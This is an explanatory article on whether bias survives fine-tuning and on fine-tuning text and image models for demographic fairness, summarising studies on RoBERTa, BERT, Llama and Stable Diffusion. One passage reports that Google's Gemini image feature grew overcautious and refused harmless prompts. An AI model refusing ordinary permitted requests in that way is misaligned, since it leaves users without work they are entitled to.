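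That change was only about 13 photographs, and it did more than switching to a different pretraining set. However, only 10% of the GeoDE network's fine-tuning images in this comparison came from Dollar Street, so the result does not show that pretraining data stop mattering once the fine-tuning data are good.

All these networks were ResNet50 classifiers, and the researchers retrained every layer. Salman and colleagues had earlier found that a bias could persist after fine-tuning on data without it, but the researchers think this was probably because that team froze some of the layers. The researchers studied only false correlations and underrepresentation, and expect other biases, such as stereotyped depiction, to transfer differently.

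This last limit matters most for image generators, because they have no correct answer to learn from when the prompt doesn't specify gender. A classifier has a correct answer for every image, so when it wrongly predicts eyebags because the person is a man, training pushes it away from that shortcut.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about text in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes in a pretrained model survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished application. The researchers call bias before fine-tuning "upstream" and bias afterwards "downstream". If the hypothesis is right, reducing upstream bias should reduce downstream bias.

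They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using a set of more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, the upstream measure was how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" or "he" with an occupation in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". The downstream measure was a ratio of true-positive rates (TPR):

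TPR ratio for occupation y = P(predicts y | occupation is y, she/her) / P(predicts y | occupation is y, he/him)

The fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography had originally used "he" rather than "she". This is a she-to-he ratio of about 0.77, where 1 is neutral.

Steed and colleagues changed a model's bias in several ways before fine-tuning it on biographies. They added random noise to its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at its input, and used a debiasing method, SentDebias, to subtract the part of the embeddings that encodes gender. They also skipped pretraining and fine-tuned a model with random parameters. None of this changed the bias after fine-tuning much. Even the model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93), so fine-tuning on the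 biographies was enough to produce that pattern.

A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the prevalence of she/her biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the true positive rate (TPR) ratio. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Balancing the numbers of she/her and he/him biographies in each occupation also failed to correct the bias, and its pattern hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). Female surgeons' biographies may still be worded differently from male surgeons', and balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording.

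The toxicity task helps explain why the bias persists. The downstream classifier tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned the identity terms left the pretrained model's pattern of bias largely intact (a correlation of 0.93), whereas it eliminated the pattern in a model without pretraining (0.09). But if even a few comments with a term such as "gay" remained, the model without pretraining learned the same bias from them.

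In this task, then, bias in either the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data was enough to make the final model biased. A model cleaned before fine-tuning can relearn the bias from the fine-tuning data, and cleaning only that data doesn't remove the bias learned in pretraining. Skipping pretraining isn't a good alternative, because it lowered accuracy on the toxicity task from 94.3% to 67.4%.

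Dataset size may explain part of the difference from the image results. Wang and Russakovsky found that the choice of pretrained network stopped mattering for eyebags after about 4,096 examples, and Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies. A developer with only a few hundred examples might see more of the upstream bias remain after fine-tuning.

#### Removing the words that carry the bias

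Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated these tests on BERT and also found that balancing the biographies did not help. They then looked for proxies, words other than pronouns that reveal gender, such as "mother", by searching BERT's internal representations for words close to "he" and "she". They checked the results by hand and deleted the top 75 words from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation.

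A second way of finding proxies gave similar results. Baksi and colleagues scored each word by how far it lies along a "gender direction", computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". They could identify the gender of a biography's subject with 96% accuracy from the average score of its words, so the text still contained a lot of gender information.

According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affect bias. The experiments were more mixed. Equalising the numbers had no effect, and removing identity terms from the toxicity data helped only when the model had not been pretrained, but removing the particular words that linked gender to occupation worked.

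Deleting words like "mother" from the training data suits a classifier, which can recognise a surgeon without them. It would make a text generator worse at its job, because a generator has to be able to write about mothers.

#### Corrections that last, and models without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also produce a less biased starting point for later training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers first fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that penalised bias. They then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it for a new task with no further debiasing. Across hate speech, toxicity, occupation and pronoun tasks, they found that the first round of fine-tuning could reduce the model's bias after the second.

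The extra round of fine-tuning can change the whole model, while SentDebias subtracts something from the word embeddings. Changes to the whole model may be harder for later training to undo, which could explain why SentDebias failed and the extra fine-tuning did not.

Many people now adapt language models by prompting them, without fine-tuning. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* examined this in Mistral, Falcon and other models that generate text from left to right. Unlike the studies of fine-tuned classifiers, it found that the pretrained models' gender bias carried over. This is unsurprising, since prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. Someone who prompts a pretrained model directly therefore can't rely on the classifier results.

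### Fine-tuning language models on debiased text

A more direct approach is to fine-tune the language model on text that contradicts or avoids the stereotype. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, tried this on BERT with as few as ten examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Hide the gendered words in a set of texts, ask BERT to fill them in, and select the texts where its confidence in the male and female words differs most.
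2. Replace the gendered words, either with neutral ones ("they") or with phrases that name both genders ("he or she").
3. Fine-tune BERT to predict the replacements from the surrounding text.

Ten examples can hold a fair amount of training signal, because the ten Wikipedia passages contained about 191 gendered words on average. The table shows the scores on gender items, with the two-gender phrases as replacements:

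| | StereoSet stereotype score (50 is neutral) | StereoSet language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs score (50 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 60.3 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
| 10 examples | 59.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| 100 examples | 58.0 | 78.7 | 54.5 |

The reductions in bias were small, and the model became worse at telling meaningful words from meaningless ones. The icat formula from the first section, which combines the two StereoSet scores, gives 66.9 for the original BERT, 65.1 after fine-tuning on ten examples and 66.0 after 100. Thakur and colleagues report higher icat values that don't follow from that formula, but those values also show no real gain from this method.

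The improvement from ten examples is also hard to distinguish from chance. Across three runs of this setup, the standard deviation was 0.7 points on StereoSet and 3.1 on CrowS-Pairs, about as large as the changes. Neutral replacements did less harm to the language modelling score (84.0 with ten examples) but left the stereotype score at 60.3.

In other runs, the team took the training examples from StereoSet, which was also one of the tests, so those results are weaker evidence. The team did not test any practical task and makes no claim about one. Given the experiments on RoBERTa, we shouldn't assume that a slightly better score on a pretrained model leads to fairer behaviour in an application.

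One of their sample outputs also shows that a changed answer may not mean less bias. In a sentence about someone "very caring and kind but not good at" their work, BERT filled in "she" before the intervention and "he" after it. The new answer goes against the stereotype, but nothing in the sentence supports "he" over "she".

More recent work tries to keep the language natural. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news commentary, then had a larger model rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the rewrites that were most ambiguous to the smaller target model. They report that fine-tuning on the remaining rewrites reduced gender bias in five models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, without reducing their language modelling ability.

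Neither of these studies reports a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same kind of text without the gender changes, so we can't tell whether the model improved because the text was debiased or because of the extra training.

#### A control for the effect of fine-tuning itself

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) included that comparison. Its system counts the words for each group in a corpus, removes strongly worded stereotypes, and swaps group words in some of the remaining sentences. Only 28% of the gendered words in the corpus were female, 22 percentage points away from an equal split. Simple swaps reduced this gap to 12 points, and a version in which a language model checked grammar and context reduced it to 8.

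A human reviewer judged 77% of the careful version's decisions about gender correct, compared with 40% for the simple one. Age and religion were harder, because a text that mentions someone's religion is often about that religion, and swapping the word makes the text false. The careful version could change so few of these sentences that it reduced the imbalance by less than 10%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the gender data. For each model they compared:

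- the pretrained model, with no further training
- a control, which they fine-tuned on a similar amount of unaltered text from the same corpus
- models fine-tuned on the two debiased versions

The control makes it possible to divide the total change in a score into two parts:

debiased − pretrained = (control − pretrained) + (debiased − control)

The first part is the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of text, and the second is the effect of debiasing it. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

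| Test | Pretrained | Control | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0 is neutral) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST, hurtful completions (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous gender questions (0 is neutral) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag, general performance (higher is better) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

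Both debiased versions scored better than the pretrained model on all four bias tests, but that comparison is misleading without the control, a model fine-tuned on unaltered text. On RedditBias, careful swaps moved the score 3.20 points towards neutral, while the control's moved 3.59 points, so the debiasing itself made the score 0.39 points worse. The control also did better than both debiased versions on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ.

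The smaller models gave mixed results too. Llama 3.2 1B did better than the control on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ when trained on debiased text, but not on RedditBias. Görge and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning on ordinary text may lower bias scores because it weakens the model in general. In the control, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell by 6.4 points. A model that is less sure which sentence is more likely may also show less preference for the stereotype. The debiased versions lost slightly less accuracy than the control, so the debiasing did not cause the loss.

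#### A clearer effect on occupations

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a …". It uses ten occupations stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male, with 100 completions for each. They report the distance from an equal split, which converts to these percentages of female words for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Occupations | Pretrained | Control | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
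|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as female | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Stereotyped as male | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 50 | 40 | 21 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on carefully swapped text brought the male-stereotyped occupations close to an equal gender split, while fine-tuning on ordinary text, the control, left them almost unchanged. The researchers describe the higher female share in the other occupations as overcorrection, but the result is better than that suggests. Although the representation of women rose overall, association bias fell, because the model's choice of gender depended less on the occupation.

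The difference between the two sets of occupations also narrowed in both smaller models. The narrowing is less convincing in Qwen3 0.6B, because female words had already reached about 95% for the female-stereotyped occupations and could hardly rise further.

The overcorrection follows from how the researchers edited the data. They swapped words only for the over-represented group, changing "he" to "she" in sentences about engineers but leaving "she" in sentences about nurses. The edited text therefore added examples that link women with engineering, but none that link men with nursing. Görge and colleagues expect that swapping in both directions would also weaken the stereotypes about women, but they did not test this.

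They offer other explanations for the inconsistent benchmark results. Their 18.7 million tokens of fine-tuning text may be too few to override associations learned from a far larger pretraining corpus. Removing stereotypes from that text gives the model no examples that contradict what it has already learned. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA usually preserves a model's existing abilities better than full fine-tuning, and it might preserve existing biases better too.

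The researchers conclude that fine-tuning should not be the only debiasing strategy and recommend starting in pretraining where possible. Their experiments support the conclusion better than the recommendation, because the researchers did not pretrain any model on debiased text. The occupation test suggests that a cheaper next step would be to design the fine-tuning data around the specific associations the pretrained model shows.

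### Chatbots in use

Commercial chatbots go through far more post-training than any model in these experiments. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of a 2024 study, describes a test of whether answers vary with the user's name, which ChatGPT can draw on even when it is irrelevant to the request. The study covered six language models and 66 tasks, using names that suggest a gender and one of four races or ethnicities. It found subtle but systematic differences between groups, so post-training had not removed every difference.

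The study is closer to real use than a fill-in test, but OpenAI acknowledges that it focuses on English text, two genders and common US names, and that users also reveal who they are in other ways. Comparing a chatbot with its own earlier checkpoints would also lack the kind of control that Görge and colleagues used. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and avoid stereotypes all at once, so a fall in bias could come from any of these.

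Companies also publish measurements of newer models, but a low rate of harmful content does not show that a model treats people equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI replayed past conversations, had the new model write a new final answer, and labelled the results automatically. Answers can pass this check even if the model recommends nursing to users named Emily and engineering to users named Greg. The same replay method could detect this bias if OpenAI ran each conversation twice with different names.

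## How are image generators fine-tuned for demographic balance?

Fine-tuning can bring an image generator close to a chosen mix of men and women, or of racial groups, at least on prompts similar to those used in training. The most detailed evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022. In one experiment, fine-tuning reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women in its pictures of workers from 67 percentage points to 16. The effect is weaker on other kinds of prompt. The measurements also rely on software that sorts faces into a few fixed groups.

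Because this bias shows only across many pictures, the training signal has to come from many pictures too. One method is to fine-tune on a balanced set of images. Runway researchers did this in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, using synthetic images whose prompts combined ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups. They report that a group fairness metric improved by 150% for perceived skin tone and 97.7% for perceived gender, but relative changes don't show how close the output came to balance. The other method is to have the generator produce a batch of images, measure the demographic mix of the people in them, and train it to reduce the difference from a target mix.

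### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has the same kinds of parts as the generators in the first section. Its text encoder comes from a CLIP model, and its denoising network is a U-Net. Starting from random noise, the U-Net uses the prompt's embeddings to predict the noise in the image code, and the model removes some of it. The model repeats this process, often about 20 times, before the decoder turns the code into a picture.

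When the prompt is fixed, such as "a photo of a doctor", the random starting noise determines which person appears in the image. If 90% of noise samples lead to images of men, fine-tuning for gender balance has to make some of those samples lead to images of women instead.

Developers can fine-tune the U-Net, the text encoder or both, usually with LoRA. They can also leave the model unchanged and train a few soft tokens, which are vectors added in front of the prompt. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any real word.

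### Matching a batch to a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, treat fairness as a matter of matching a distribution that the user chooses. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model generates a batch of images from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
2. A face detector finds the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group.
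3. The method draws one random target group per image from the chosen distribution. It then assigns these targets to the images so that the images have to change as little as possible in total.
4. Averaging over many such draws gives each image a most likely target and a confidence in it. Images whose confidence is below a threshold C get no target.
5. A loss penalises each remaining image according to how far the classifier's verdict is from its target.

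For a batch of N images, the loss in the last step is

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × (−log pᵢ(yᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the target for image i, cᵢ is the confidence in that target, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the classifier assigns to it. The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold C and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a batch has eight images, the target is half women, and C is 0.8, the value Shen and colleagues used for gender. Drawing the targets is like tossing eight coins. If the images are ranked by how much they look like women, the third image gets the target "woman" whenever at least three coins come up "woman". This happens 85.5% of the time, which is above C.

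| Image | Classifier's probability of "woman" | Chance that the target is "woman" | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.996 | Woman | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.965 | Woman | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.855 | Woman | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.637 | None | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.363 | None | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.145 | Man | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.035 | Man | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.004 | Man | 0.02 |

The average loss is about 0.33, and images 2 and 3 account for 94% of it. Training therefore pushes those two towards looking like women and barely changes the others. Images 4 and 5 get no target because a random sample of eight people, with women and men equally likely, often includes three or five women, so requiring an exact four-four split would be too strict.

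On its own, this loss could distort the pictures to satisfy the classifier, so Shen and colleagues add two more terms:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

L_img penalises differences from the picture that the original model makes from the same noise. L_face penalises faces that are unlike every face in a set of real photographs. The weight λ_img depends on whether an image has to change. In the gender experiment, it is 8 if the original picture already shows the target group. Otherwise it is 1.6 for the background and 0.32 for the face, so the face can change while the rest of the scene is kept.

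The last difficulty is getting the loss back to the parameters. The final code z₀ results from a chain of denoising steps, and each step depends on the ones before it. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

dz₀/dθ = −Σₜ Aₜ Bₜ ∂εₜ/∂θ

where θ stands for the parameters, εₜ is the noise predicted at step t, Aₜ is a fixed weight, and Bₜ collects the influence of step t on all later steps. Bₜ grows exponentially towards the noisy end of the chain, so the first few steps swamp the rest and the gradient becomes erratic. In a simple test with the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 training iterations. Shen and colleagues replace Aₜ with 1 and Bₜ with the identity matrix, which treats the code entering each step as fixed. With the simplified gradient, −Σₜ ∂εₜ/∂θ, the loss fell.

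### Results on unseen occupations

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias measure is the average difference between the shares of any two groups, so 0 means perfect balance and, for gender, 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16.

| Model | Gender (2 groups) | Race (4 groups) | Gender and race (8 groups) |
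|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The score of 0.16 overstates the remaining gender imbalance because the researchers measured gender on only 60 images per prompt. With so few images, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance. A standard measure of how well the images match their prompts stayed at 0.39.

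Because each batch comes from a single prompt, the method balances every occupation separately, which reduces association bias as well as representation bias. However, it reduces bias only for the attributes in the target. Fine-tuning for race alone left gender bias slightly higher than before.

Four earlier methods, which edit the prompt, its embeddings or the model's internal calculations, left gender bias between 0.47 and 0.98 on the same test. That comparison may not hold for other generators. With the same prompt wording, the worst of the four, debias VL, raised bias from 0.67 to 0.98 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.49 in version 2.1.

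Training only five soft tokens reduced gender bias to 0.24, almost as low as training the text encoder (0.23) or the U-Net (0.22). Training the text encoder and U-Net together reduced it to 0.17. Five tokens can't teach the model much about what a woman geologist looks like, so it must have learned to draw one in pretraining. Fine-tuning suits this kind of bias because it only has to correct a skewed default. The same may not be true for groups that the model draws badly even when the prompt names them.

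### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Fine-tuning reduces bias less as prompts differ more from the training template. Shen and colleagues also tested 40 occupation-related captions from a web dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On these, fine-tuning reduced gender bias from 0.60 to 0.32, but racial bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. For "a beautiful painting of woman" in a named artist's style, the fine-tuned model generated more Asian women than the original but no more Black or Indian women.

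Adding other prompts to the training set helps. The researchers trained another version on a mixture of occupations, sports, styled captions and descriptions of people, then tested it on new prompts of each type:

| Type of prompt | Gender bias, before and after | Racial bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.10 |
| Sports | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| Occupations with a style or context | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.19 |
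| Descriptions of people | 0.37 → 0.18 | 0.36 → 0.13 |

A developer therefore has to anticipate the kinds of requests users will make. Even then, the correction is uneven. Gender bias in sports, for example, fell by only a third.

### LightFair and the text encoder

Shen and colleagues' method takes a lot of compute because it generates images and passes a loss back through every denoising step. *LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by working directly on the text encoder's output.

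CLIP places texts and images in the same space, where similar meanings lie close together. Han and colleagues found that the embedding of "CEO" lies closer to the average embedding of pictures of male CEOs than to that of female CEOs, while "nurse" lies closer to the average for female nurses. Across 80 occupations, the generated pictures were more skewed when this difference in distance was larger. In six occupations they compared, the difference was larger in the finished images than in the text embeddings, which suggests that the U-Net amplifies a bias it receives from the encoder. The evidence linking the text embeddings to the skew in the pictures is a correlation, and the distances were measured with CLIP itself.

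Their main loss makes the neutral prompt equally similar to each group's pictures. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embedding of "doctor" and the average embedding of pictures of doctors from group i, and s̄ is the mean of these similarities over the set of groups A, then

ℓₒ = √[ (1/|A|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

The first term of the loss is the standard deviation of the similarities between a word's embedding and pictures of each group. If "doctor" has a similarity of 0.30 to the male pictures and 0.24 to the female ones, this term is 0.03, and it reaches zero when the two similarities are equal. A second term penalizes any difference between how well "male doctor" fits the male pictures and how well "female doctor" fits the female ones. A third keeps "doctor" close to pictures of doctors in general, since an embedding could otherwise be equally far from both groups and mean nothing useful.

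Han and colleagues prove that equal distances give equal shares of each group, but only under some assumptions. One is that the chance of drawing a group is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function of distance. A real U-Net need not follow that function, and the bias that remained after training shows that it does so only approximately.

During generation, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising steps and the fine-tuned one guides the rest. The general layout forms early, while hair and facial features appear later, so switching encoders at this point can change a person's apparent gender without disturbing the composition.

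Han and colleagues tested both their own method and that of Shen and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six occupations. The quality figures below come from the gender experiment, and the cost figures come from *LightFair*'s appendix.

| | Original | Shen and colleagues | LightFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (0 is balanced) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Racial bias, 3 groups (0 is balanced) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
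| Gap between genders in how well images fit the prompt | 1.90 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| Fit between image and prompt (higher is better) | 29.31 | 29.34 | 30.57 |
| Distance from real face photographs, FID (lower is better) | 275 | 278 | 234 |
| Parameters trained | – | 18.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Time per training iteration | – | 14.4 s | 2.4 s |

LightFair's lead on bias is small. The gender scores have a spread of 0.07 to 0.08 over five repeats, as large as the difference between the two methods. The reduction in computing time is clearer, though time per iteration doesn't show the total. Han and colleagues ran their experiments on a consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA 4090, whereas each of Shen and colleagues' main runs took about 48 hours on eight A100s, which are data-centre chips. The FID result should be treated with some caution as a measure of quality, because the real photographs come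 from FairFace, a dataset built for demographic balance. A generator can improve its FID just by showing a wider range of people.

Han and colleagues' tests also provide an independent check on the older method. It cut gender bias by about half in their tests, compared with two-thirds in the original study, which used different occupations and prompt wording. LightFair has been tested more narrowly. Its 30 more natural prompts cover the same six occupations as its main experiment, and on those prompts gender bias fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

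Han and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate the images for fairness on a five-point scale. LightFair averaged 4.3, Shen and colleagues' method 3.2 and the original model 1.9. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, a lightweight method that adjusts the prompt's embeddings, averaged 3.8, although its measured gender bias of 0.46 was higher than that of Shen and colleagues' method. The raters agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.16, where 1 is full agreement).

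### Newer generators

Many current image generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net, and correcting the text encoder may reduce bias less in these models. In a preliminary test on a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion, LightFair lowered bias only from 0.33 to 0.29.

*FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that bias in a multimodal diffusion transformer can form or grow after the prompt has left the encoder, because text and image tokens influence each other in every layer. A U-Net, by contrast, uses the text embeddings without changing them. The researchers replaced the output of one transformer layer at a time with the output from a different prompt, and measured how far the final image moved towards that prompt. A few layers had most of the influence.

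Chen and colleagues learn a direction for each demographic attribute and add it to the activations in a few layers during part of the denoising process, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. They report that this reduces gender and racial bias in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 with almost no extra computing time. They object to fine-tuning because it is costly for large deployed systems and every new fairness target needs another round of training and a separate checkpoint.

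The second half of that objection is weaker for methods that train a small add-on, since a developer can store many add-ons for one model. Han and colleagues trained one for gender and another for race, then loaded both at once. Bias across the six combined groups fell from 0.29 to 0.14 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, without a third round of training. A target that the existing add-ons don't cover would still need more training.

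Researchers have been slow to move to newer models. *Debias Anything* (October 2026) presents a debiasing method that needs no supervision, but its text-to-image experiments still use Stable Diffusion 1.5. It improves on earlier comparisons by evaluating methods at the same level of fairness. In LightFair's table, by contrast, the methods differ in both balance and image quality, so readers can't tell how much quality each would lose to reach the same balance.

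### Choosing the target

Distribution matching lets a developer specify the mix of people the model should show. Shen and colleagues set a target of 25% older people, defined as about 39 and above, alongside equal shares for gender and race. The fine-tuned model averaged 24.8% older people. The original model averaged 20.2% but varied widely, and it drew every senator as old. Balancing only gender and race had lowered the share of older people to 14.7%, so attributes outside the target can drift. Han and colleagues adjusted LightFair to aim for gender ratios of 7:3 and 3:7 for doctors. The original model drew doctors as male nine times out of ten.

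Choosing a target is a value judgement. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites research in which a model prompted with "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in its training images. A developer could aim for that 25%, women's share of engineering jobs in labour statistics, or half. The survey also notes that Shen and colleagues optimise towards a target without specifying how close the results must come to it. A target that suits "a doctor" may be wrong for a prompt that implies the demographics of the people shown, as with the historical scenes that led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people in 2024.

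### Dependence on demographic classifiers

A developer can set targets only for groups that the system can recognise. Shen and colleagues began with the seven race categories in FairFace but merged them into four because their classifiers had trouble telling some apart. One combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a model could fill that quarter with only white faces and still meet the target. The gender classifier has two categories, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does nothing for non-binary people or people of mixed race. The method is also limited to faces, and may marginalise people whose features are unusual for their group.

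Classifier errors also shift the result. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of women as men and makes no errors on men, a batch it classifies as half women is really about 56% women. Some evaluations correct for this, but doing so requires labelled data. *Debias Anything* corrects for errors on gender and eyeglasses in its tests on celebrity faces, but not on race, which the dataset doesn't label.

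A more serious problem is that fine-tuning can exploit flaws in the classifier. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net, the model got better at producing faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but people saw as the other. They therefore recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or soft tokens, which favors changes to the person's overall appearance over changes to small pixel details. They also used separately trained classifiers for evaluation, though classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

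*FairGen* (2024) says earlier debiasing methods are limited by their reliance on accurate classifiers, and instead trains small adapters to find the direction for each attribute inside the model. LightFair also trains without a demographic classifier, because it gets its examples by prompting the generator for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". It therefore depends on how the generator already depicts each group. If the generator draws every "female doctor" as young and slim, LightFair will use that as its reference for women doctors, and a count of men and women will still show an improvement.

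## What does fine-tuning for fairness damage or leave hidden?

Fine-tuning a model to be fairer can make it ignore real differences between groups or handle a minority dialect worse. It can also improve the model's answers to direct questions about race while leaving stereotypes that indirect tests still detect. Later training can undo part of the correction. Several of the studies behind these findings tested prompts or general post-training instead of fine-tuning aimed at fairness. None included a comparison with a model pretrained on debiased data, so they can't show that changing the pretraining data would do better.

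### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. It paused the feature about three weeks later, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). Users had complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and about the app's apparent refusal to draw white people.

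Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as "football players", but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

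Raghavan doesn't say what the tuning involved. It could have been fine-tuning, extra instructions added to the user's prompt, or both, so the case isn't clear evidence against fine-tuning. But a developer could make the same mistake with any distribution-matching method that applies one target to every prompt. Olmo 3's drift towards female characters was a milder overshoot, and it can't be checked against the historical record as a picture of Nazi soldiers can, because a fictional carpenter has no correct gender.

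### Questions on which groups differ

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test for it. The correct answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half. In one question of the first kind, a clothing store forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to say which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

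The researchers compute two scores from the answers:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the groups differ, A counts the answers that name the right group, B those that name the wrong one, and C those that treat the groups alike. On questions where neither group should be singled out, D and E count the answers that single out one or the other. A perfect model scores 1 on both metrics, and random guessing scores one-third.

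Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions where groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. It names the right group in 600 of the first set and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/800 = 0.75. If training makes the model more reluctant to distinguish between groups, these counts might fall to 300 and 50. CtxtAware then rises to 0.86 while DiffAware falls to 0.30. A benchmark with only the second kind of question would show accuracy rising from 80% to 95% but would not measure the drop in DiffAware.

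Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular benchmarks of this kind, BBQ and a test of decisions about loans and jobs, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers then added instructions such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised DiffAware but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

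These were prompts, and the evidence on training suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues also had the base versions of five of the models, and instruction tuning improved both scores. Some of that gain may come from the models getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. Still, the results don't show that ordinary post-training destroys correct distinctions. The risk is that a developer fine-tunes a model to follow the same rule as the debiasing prompts, then checks it with a benchmark that can't detect the damage.

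Four of the eight question sets also depend on value judgements, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer marked correct. The prompts lowered scores mainly on these sets, but also on the factual ones, where that objection doesn't apply.

### Detoxification and African American English

Detoxification means steering a language model away from insults, slurs and threats. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that it could harm some of the people it was supposed to protect. They tested four methods on GPT-2, a model from 2019:

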